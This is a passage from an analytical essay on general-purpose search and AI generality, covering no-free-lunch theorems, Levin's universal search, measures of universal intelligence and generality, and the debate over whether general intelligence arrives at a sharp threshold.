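These experiments show that training can produce a procedure that learns functions not in its training data. This procedure is a general algorithm within a family such as linear functions, and the image results suggest that the family can be fairly broad. Whether it counts as search is less clear. A network that chooses among stored tasks compares each candidate with the examples, which fits Sourbut's narrower definition of search. Ridge regression, however, is nearly the same as the least-squares formula he wanted to exclude. So the network may become less like a search as it becomes more general.

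Learning many functions is also different from pursuing many goals. Like the least-squares formula, each regression network takes new data with every prompt but always has the same goal of minimizing the squared error of its next prediction.

Researchers could test for breadth over goals by stating the goal in the prompt. Suppose the same input appears three times, with outputs of 1, 1 and 7, and then appears again as the query. The best prediction depends on how the researchers measure error.

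| Goal | Best answer |
| --- | --- |
| Smallest total squared error | 3 (the mean) |
| Smallest total absolute error | 1 (the median) |
| Smallest worst-case error | 4 (halfway between 1 and 7) |

A network trained only on squared error would answer 3 every time. If researchers trained a network on only the first two goals and it answered 4 when given a description of the third, better line fitting couldn't explain the result. A harder test would require an action instead of a prediction. For example, after giving the network (1, 2) and (2, 4), the user might ask which input produces an output of 10. The network would have to learn the function and then use it to find 5. To show that it can handle new functions as well as new goals, it would have to pass such tests on families of functions that were also missing from its training.

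## What does generality cost in efficiency?

A transformer that can fit any linear function does slightly worse on its training functions than one that only has to recognise them, because it allows for functions that the narrower network can rule out. People who suspect that every kind of generality worsens performance in this way often cite the no-free-lunch theorems.

### Averaging over every possible problem

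Igel and Toussaint state the no-free-lunch theorem for search in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. An unknown function assigns a value to each of a finite number of points. A search algorithm probes one point at a time, never repeats a point, and can use the values it has seen to choose the next point. If every possible function is equally likely, all such algorithms do equally well on average, however we score the values they find.

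The smallest case has two points, A and B, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the goal is to find a 1.

| Value at A | Value at B | Probes needed, starting at A | Probes needed, starting at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | there is no 1 | there is no 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either starting point finds a 1 immediately on two of the four functions. A cleverer strategy after that doesn't help, because knowing the value at A gives no information about the value at B. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that always heads downhill is no better at finding low values than one that always heads uphill.

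Real problems usually have more structure. Suppose 1,000 points lie in a row, and their values rise to a single peak and then fall. A search can find the peak in at most 20 probes by repeatedly comparing the two middle points of those remaining and discarding the half on the lower side. If every order of the values were equally likely, any algorithm would need 500.5 probes on average to find the highest.

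Igel and Toussaint proved that algorithms tie only if every rearrangement of a function's values is as likely as the original. Functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points can form 65,535 non-empty sets. If all functions in a set are equally likely, algorithms tie on only 31 of those sets. Any rule that stops neighbouring points from having very different values also breaks the tie. In experiments reported in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) found no overall winner on a uniformly sampled set of functions, but found stable rankings on new functions made by adding and subtracting the old ones.

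Wolpert warns that this doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. An algorithm has to match the problems it is used on, and the halving method can miss the highest point if the row has two peaks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a preference for simplicity can suit many kinds of problem, though not every conceivable one. Nearly all possible datasets are too random to have a short description, but real ones are much simpler, and neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated domains.

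The theorem for search also covers only algorithms that learn about a problem by sampling it. It doesn't cover a planner that uses the rules of a domain, because the planner has a great deal of information about the problem before it tries anything.

### Running every program at once

A search process can apply to far more problems than any planner and still have no practical use. In the early 1970s, for example, the mathematician Leonid Levin found a single method for solving every problem whose solutions a computer can check.

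*Algorithmic Information Theory* explains Levin's universal search by starting with two programs. If we don't know which will solve a problem faster, we can run both at half speed and stop when either finds a solution. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's search extends this to every possible program. It can't divide its time equally among infinitely many, so a program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. A one-bit program gets half and a two-bit program gets a quarter. No program is allowed to be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. Most programs produce nonsense or never finish, so the search checks each output and discards the failures.

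If a three-bit program solves a problem in 5 steps, it gets an eighth of the time, so universal search needs about 40 steps. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the general bound:

T_U ≤ 2^l × T_A

Here T_U is the time universal search takes, and T_A is the time the best program, of length l, takes alone. The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the problem's size, so in theory universal search is as fast as the best program to within a constant factor.

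Universal search can take up to 2^l times as long as the program it finds, where l is that program's length in bits. A 100-bit program is about as long as a 12-letter word stored as text, and it gives a factor of about 10³⁰. If that program took a microsecond, universal search would take up to 40 million billion years. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* presents a variant that avoids this factor but adds a fixed delay that is even larger.

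Universal search fits Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search very well, because it accepts any goal a computer can check and eventually returns a plan that meets it, if one exists. But the definition sets no time limit, and without one, breadth is easy to achieve and of little use.

Levin doubts that the constant has to be so large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) points out that our brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove theorems and design nuclear weapons. He suspects that brains have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Such guessing would need an extremely compact programming language, since each wasted bit doubles the time. He says this is only a feeling and leaves open whether every algorithm for such problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many cases.

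Part of mathematicians' success probably comes from education, which gives them centuries of other people's ideas to start with. Achille and Soatto argue that experience makes universal search practical by shortening the programs it has to find, for example by letting a solver reuse parts of old solutions. If training supplied 70 bits of a 100-bit program, the slowdown factor would fall to about a billion, and the search would take 18 minutes instead of 40 million billion years. They proved that the bits saved can't exceed the information that the training data shares with the solution.

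They also point out that a model with unlimited computing power could solve everything by brute force without learning anything, so they would judge solvers by their success per unit of time or computation.

### Weak methods

Useful methods lie between universal search and a formula for one problem. Newell, who helped create GPS, wanted a theory of how a method's generality relates to its power, or how efficiently it solves problems. Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* says he hoped to treat every method as an improvement on "generate and test", which proposes candidates and checks each one. Generate and test, hill climbing and heuristic search are all weak methods, which need little information about a problem but have little power.

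Generate and test can open any safe with three dials numbered from 0 to 99, but it may have to try a million combinations. If we know that the owner always sets the last dial to 50, we can generate only the 10,000 combinations that end in 50. This is a hundred times faster, but it fails on safes with a different last number. Bennett and Dietterich call this kind of change "test incorporation", because it moves knowledge from the test into the generator. In the extreme case, the generator produces only the answer and no test is needed, as when we solve x + 3 = 10 by subtracting 3 from 10 to get 7.

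In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) tried to avoid choosing a method in advance. They wrote a core program in Soar, to which people could add rules about a task. Soar's rules interact only through preferences, so people can combine them simply by putting them in one list. Without task rules, the program has little to guide its choices. A rule that prefers the move with the best score would turn it into a hill climber, and another could stop it from returning to positions it had already tried.

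The trade-off between generality and power therefore applies more to a fixed method than to a system that can take in knowledge. Such a system can be slow in an unfamiliar domain and fast in a familiar one. But Bennett and Dietterich point out that people still had to write the rules, although Soar's chunking later automated a simple version of that work. Laird and Newell also expected their approach to break down once the knowledge about a task became complex enough, but they didn't know at what point.

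### Dividing by the resources used

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measures optimization in bits, according to how rare equally good outcomes are. Opening a safe when one combination in a million works is worth about 20 bits, because halving a million about 20 times leaves one. "Cross-domain" excludes a program that can only play chess, and "efficient" means dividing the optimization by the resources used.

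The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing bits of optimization by resources makes little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky mostly agreed. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second is probably much better designed, because random guessing would take about a trillion times as many tries to match its result as to match the first's.

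Yudkowsky fell back on ranking systems by how well they do with the same resources. This leaves some pairs unranked, such as two programs where one does better given a second and the other does better given an hour. Hanson preferred to describe how a system's output changes with each of its inputs. The curves of success against computation do this for one input.

A commenter named Toby raised a different problem. Producing ten million binary digits that are all the same is worth 9,999,999 bits, because only two of the possible outputs qualify, yet a few lines of code can do it. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is worth fewer bits but seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we think of the short program effortlessly. It would be harder than the song for a system that could only submit guesses to a checker. This seems right, but it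 means that an efficiency score depends on whether we count the work of finding the program.

### Charging for design and training

A chess engine's programmers did much of its work in advance, as did whoever paid to train a neural network. If we ignore that work, a table of stored answers looks like a brilliant search process. If we charge all of it to every problem, any trained system looks hopeless. A reasonable compromise is to spread it over the problems the system will solve:

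cost per problem = D/N + r

where D is the cost of design and training, N is the number of problems, and r is the cost of running the system once.

Suppose an existing general solver takes an hour per problem, while a specialized solver for one domain takes 1,000 hours to build and then a minute per problem.

| Problems to solve | General solver | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 in one domain | 2,000 hours | 1,033 hours |
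| 200 in each of ten domains | 2,000 hours | 10,033 hours |

Both rows have the same number of problems, but the specialist wins only when they are all in one domain. The general solver also had to be built, but that effort can be spread over all its users. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, which would be absurd for training one small network but might be worthwhile if thousands of people used the result.

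Which resources to count also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding what to build should count all the resources each system would need, including those for development, while someone who already has both systems should count only the resources they will use from now on.

### A general program that writes specialized ones

*Dominion* (Kotthoff, 2010) describes a way to get some of the benefits of both general and specialized constraint solvers. A constraint solver assigns values to variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions. For example, it might place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Dominion uses Minion, a general constraint solver, to make specialized ones.

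Dominion's analyser reads a problem and lists the types of variable and constraint it needs. Its generator then produces a version of Minion with only those types and without other code the problem doesn't require. Kotthoff also planned to have the analyser treat solver design as a constraint problem. The variables would be design decisions, such as which algorithm to use for each constraint, and the solution would be a specification for the new solver.

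Even the basic version produced solvers that were significantly faster than Minion. Kotthoff tested it on four kinds of problem, including placing queens and scheduling golfers into groups. The speedup varied, and for two of the four kinds it was much larger on the biggest problems. In the few cases where Minion was faster, the difference was noise.

These times exclude the few minutes needed to analyse each problem and then generate and compile the solver. If this took three minutes and the new solver cut the running time by 20% (a made-up figure), Dominion would save time overall only on a problem that took Minion more than 15 minutes. But a generated solver also works on other problems with the same types of variable and constraint, so users could make up the three minutes over 90 problems that each took Minion ten seconds.

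The system as a whole can be general even when each solver it builds is narrow. A solver that Dominion builds for placing queens may be unable to schedule golfers, but Dominion can build another one in a few minutes. A user who only wants a solution has no reason to care that a narrow program produced it. Classical planners do something similar when they use relaxation to compute a new heuristic for each problem, as did GPT-6 Astra when it wrote its own search tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game. The fair measure of such a system's speed is the time from receiving the problem to returning the answer, including the time spent building tools.

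The range of problems Dominion can handle still depends on Minion. Dominion can leave out parts that a problem doesn't need, but this version couldn't create a type of constraint that Minion lacked.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI developers should stop aiming for generality, mainly because resources are limited. If a system spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem to show that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problems. They also note that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for its capacity.

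Their best example is AlphaFold, which dramatically improved predictions of protein structure with a design and training specific to that problem. They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse at each than a specialized system, unless it had specialized parts. They accept that large amounts of computation tend to beat hand-written knowledge, but argue that even a system that needs to be told very little about proteins benefits from concentrating on them.

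Goldfeder and colleagues don't think people are general either. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by computer standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered a similar claim from LeCun, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers brains general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

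Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic amounts of time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because being able to solve anything in principle is a very weak requirement that universal search already meets.

A better reply is that useful tasks have a lot in common, as the results of Goldblum and colleagues suggest. The argument about dividing energy among infinitely many tasks assumes that nothing learned on one task helps with another. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, but 80 of those units teach things common to all ten. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one general system would need 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. The general system might still not match every specialist at its own task, and competition for capacity could reduce the saving.

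Goldfeder and colleagues recommend something close to what other people call generality. They want AI that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They say this is most similar to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but object to calling it general. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether one system should do all the work itself or hand it to specialists.

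For each problem, a general system could estimate how often similar ones will come up and use that to decide whether to build a specialist. Biologists want the structures of millions of proteins, which easily justifies building one. The LessWrong administrator had to find emergency housing only once, so writing a program just for that would have taken more effort than it saved.

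## Is generality a matter of degree, or is there a threshold?

To say how much breadth a specialist gives up, we need a measure of breadth, and average performance across domains doesn't work. A solver that solves 90% of the problems in two of ten domains and none in the other eight has the same 18% average as one that solves 18% in every domain. Dhar and colleagues, who define generality as expected performance, acknowledge that an average also can't distinguish a system that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest.

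### Weighting environments by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that covers every environment a computer could simulate. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no separate term for the goal, because an environment's rules determine what earns reward. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.

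By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and acts randomly otherwise. The LessWrong wiki's *Intelligence* page similarly compares Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, who lost to it at chess but would have beaten it at almost anything else.

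The weights break the tie between our two solvers, but not because one performs evenly across domains. Suppose each of the ten domains takes one more bit to describe than the one before, so their relative weights are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1,024.

| Solver | Relative score |
| --- | --- |
| 90% in the two simplest domains | 0.675 |
| 18% in all ten | 0.180 |
| 90% in the two most complex domains | 0.003 |

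A specialist can therefore score almost four times as high as the all-rounder or about one-seventieth as high, depending on its specialty. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost every environment takes more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects this justification.

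Description lengths also depend on the programming language, or formally, the "reference machine" that runs the descriptions. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But even a few bits can change the scores a lot. If another language described the two most complex domains in eight fewer bits, the size of one letter of ordinary text, and left the other lengths unchanged, the specialist in the last row would score 0.675, more than twice the all-rounder's new score.

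Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any program that chooses actions, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once an agent departs from that program's choices. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

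People could agree on a machine in advance, much as the planning competitions fixed an input language. They still couldn't calculate the scores exactly, because no procedure can compute K in general. For this reason, Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Success at each level of difficulty

A complex environment can also be easy. In Legg and Hutter's example, the environment has a rich set of rules but gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) starts from difficulty rather than complexity, and measures capability and generality separately.

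They plot ψ(h), the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. To get generality, they first compute M, the area under h × ψ(h), which grows when the successes fall on harder problems. Then

spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. A system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. On a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, these three systems have the same capability:

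| Problems solved | Capability | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All those below difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Half of those at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
| Only those above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 |

Under Dhar and colleagues' version, a system looks less general if it also solves harder problems, whereas this formula records the difference as capability. It can therefore describe an assistant that does all simple tasks but no harder ones as highly general and not very capable.

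For our two solvers, the result depends on which problems the all-rounder solves. Suppose the problems in every domain are distributed evenly from difficulty 0 to 10, and the specialist solves 18% of all the problems at each level, which gives it a spread of 3.8. If the all-rounder solves the easiest 18% in each domain, its spread is zero. But if it solves a random 18%, its spread is also 3.8, and the measure doesn't distinguish it from the specialist.

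This is odd if generality means covering many domains. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept it because they want a measure that doesn't depend on how people sort problems into domains, since the sorting is often arbitrary. In their view, if a system fails on easy problems, there is some kind of problem it can't handle, whether or not we have a name for that kind.

In a comparison of 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter-series puzzles, two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They could continue some difficult series based on arithmetic progressions, but failed on simple series that followed other patterns.

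The measure needs a scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale affects the ranking, just as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify species of iris. When they rated a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they instead used the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general was a support vector machine. Choosing a scale would be harder for problems as different as Sokoban and scheduling nurses.

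### Systems that can't be ranked

We can sometimes compare the generality of two planners without choosing a scale. If one planner solves everything another does and more, it is more general. But if one solves Sokoban and sliding-tile puzzles, and the other solves Sokoban and delivery problems, each can solve something the other can't, so we can rank them only by deciding how much sliding tiles matter compared with deliveries.

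In most pairs of systems, each can probably handle some domain that the other can't. Suppose two systems each have an even chance of handling each of ten domains, independently. The chance that one can handle everything the other can is only about 11%. Real systems are less independent, since a domain that is easy for one is often easy for another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that the problem disappears if both systems have a spread of zero, because the more capable one then solves everything the other does.

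Allowing more environments makes it harder to rank agents. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents behave identically until some point and then choose differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives nothing for any other, while another environment does the same for the second agent's choice. So calling one agent "more general than" another without weighting the environments makes sense only for a limited class of problems.

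*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) also treats intelligent systems as only partially ordered. This allows for degrees of generality, but it means there may be no single scale that ranks every system.

### The case for degrees

A trained network might move gradually from specialised heuristics to general search. For example, a language model trained on chess games could at first store good replies to common positions, then learn to look a move or two ahead, and then use the same kind of lookahead in other games. As the problems became more varied, its stored rules would apply less often and it would rely more on search. A network halfway along would have several pieces of search that each work in a few situations, so it seems arbitrary to say that it either has general search or doesn't.

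Legg and Hutter describe a similar progression among hand-built agents. Their crude learner can't discover that it should alternate between two actions, because its table doesn't record its last action, but an agent with a slightly longer memory can. That agent still won't climb a playground slide if resting at the bottom gives a small reward and climbing gives none until the slide down, but one that adds up its next two expected rewards will. Each small change lets the agent handle a new class of environments.

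Breadth also has several dimensions, which need not increase together. A system can accept more goals, handle more environments, make longer plans or need less help with encoding. Even capability and generality, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define them, were only weakly correlated in most of 13 comparisons among people, animals and programs, though the correlation reached 0.92 for recognising objects.

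*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel were objecting to an earlier scheme with only two levels, "narrow" and "general". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) goes further and treats intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which a crow, a child and a language model occupy different regions.

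Five levels are better than two, but they still rank every system on a single scale. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) notes the objection that different kinds of cognition don't have to form a hierarchy. That seems right for search too, though it counts against a single threshold as much as against a single scale.

### The case for a threshold

Wentworth suggests that a system's abilities could grow rapidly if it "groks" general-purpose search. In grokking, a network first seems only to have memorised its training examples, then starts to get new ones right after much more training. He thinks rapid growth is especially likely if the system has already learned many general heuristics.

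The order matters because learning to search makes a much bigger difference to a system that already has many skills. Suppose a system has ten skills and uses each for one task. If it then learns to search over sequences of three skills, it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences to choose from. A system with only three skills would have 27.

Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. By general intelligence he means the ability to take any goal and any newly learned concept and work out how to use the concept, without trial and error. Suppose you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, read the rules, and had an hour to prepare for a match against someone who plays at random. Ruthenis expects that you would quickly see that the centre square is useful, before playing even an imaginary game. He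 thinks other animals can't do this, and that they learn what a new fruit is and whether it is worth eating in a single step, by tasting it.

In 2023 Ruthenis suspected that language models couldn't do it either. Given that "vulpnftj" equals −1, a model correctly computes 3 + vulpnftj as 2, although that name probably never appeared in its training data. Ruthenis thought the model might just be inserting the name into a stored arithmetic routine, and that a vast collection of such routines could explain everything models did. He conceded that this was very hard to test from outside, since a game that looks new might be close to games the model had already learned. Inventing a field of science would settle the matter, but he thought only a strongly superhuman system could do that.

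This makes his threshold difficult to use. When GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, a believer in the threshold could say either that the model had crossed it or that the model had a larger collection of routines. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis still expected that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach general intelligence. Success at new games is evidence against that forecast only if he would accept some achievement short of a new science as a sign of generality.

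### Does universal computation provide a precedent?

Ruthenis's main analogy is with universal computation. A system is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough memory and time. The threshold is sharp, and a system that falls just short of it can't perform some computations at all.

The threshold for computational universality is very low. Rule 110 is universal, yet it consists only of a row of cells that switch on and off according to a table with eight entries, and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. A commenter on Ruthenis's post used this example to argue that the threshold for general thinking might also be very low, and that AI might have crossed it decades ago. Another commenter pointed out that some universal programming languages are extremely awkward to use.

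Universality concerns what a system can compute in principle, however much time or memory it needs. A machine that can only add one, subtract one and check for zero is universal if it can store numbers of any size. To multiply a million by a million, it has to add one at least a trillion times, while an ordinary processor needs a single instruction. Levin's universal search is an extreme example of how much computation a universal method can require. For a search process that has to return good plans in a reasonable time, most of the important differences are among systems that are already universal.

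Ruthenis clarified that the system needs both universality and a planner that can use whatever models it builds. The first commenter answered that this combination had also long existed, at least in theory. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its world, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. The commenter said that practical approximations of AIXI hadn't brought improvements comparable to those from other advances. This seems to me the strongest objection to the analogy, because it applies to the combination that Ruthenis considers decisive.

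The analogy partly holds, because a network with a fixed number of steps differs in kind from one without that limit. A language model gets past the limit by writing out its reasoning, but that alone doesn't make it good at planning.

### Three claims about a sudden change

"There is a threshold" can mean that the concept of generality has a sharp boundary, that general search appears suddenly during training, or that a system's achievements suddenly improve. None of these implies the others. For example, universal search meets a sharply defined standard of generality, but it isn't a product of training and achieves almost nothing in practice. A network could also acquire general search suddenly during training but achieve little more than before if it had few skills to combine.

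Only arguments about definitions can settle whether generality has a sharp boundary. Wentworth's "fairly broad range" of problems has no such boundary, because adding one more kind of problem never seems to turn a narrow system into a general one. We can still draw a line at the human range. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's top level requires an agent to perform the whole range of human cognitive tasks, and Chollet also defines generality by comparison with people. Such a line may be useful, but its position depends on what humans happen to be able to do.

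The best evidence for a sudden change during training comes from small networks. The task-diversity transition in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments is fairly sharp, but it depends on the number of training tasks, so it doesn't show that a network changes suddenly during training. Grokking is closer to what Wentworth had in mind, though even there the change inside the network may be gradual. Vendrov, commenting on Wentworth's post, cited a case in which a penalty on large weights slowly favoured a general algorithm over a memorised one. Ruthenis likewise expects training to build the machinery gradually before it "snaps together".

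Test scores can exaggerate how sudden a change is. If a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer, steady progress on each step looks like this:

| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

For a better test, researchers could save copies of a network throughout training and give each one new goals that its learned behaviors can't satisfy. They could then look inside the copies to see whether one mechanism had begun to serve many goals, and how quickly that happened.

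Even if generality has a threshold, crossing it may not cause a sudden change in achievement. Ruthenis expects a delay between acquiring general intelligence and making full use of it, and notes that modern humans spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilizations. His critic in the comments thinks that people differ from other animals mainly because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge, which needs no new mental mechanism. The human case can't easily decide between these explanations because, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out, it is the only example of general intelligence we have. *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* also objects that a sudden jump, if there is one, could end at or below human level.

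The record of AI progress is also hard to interpret. One side of the debate in *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* expects abilities to keep growing fairly smoothly, and the other replies that the absence of a jump so far doesn't mean there will never be one. The reply is fair, but smooth progress doesn't support a theory that predicts a jump without a date, either.

Achievements could also increase sharply without any new mechanism. A commenter on Ruthenis's post compared intelligence to the sum of a geometric series. Suppose each useful discovery leads, on average, to r more. One discovery then produces a total of 1/(1 − r), counting itself, which is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9. At r = 1 the total has no limit. A small, gradual increase in r near 1 would therefore raise the total enormously, though time, materials and computing power would eventually limit real discoveries.

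Sometimes a jump in performance comes from a change outside the model, as when a new harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.
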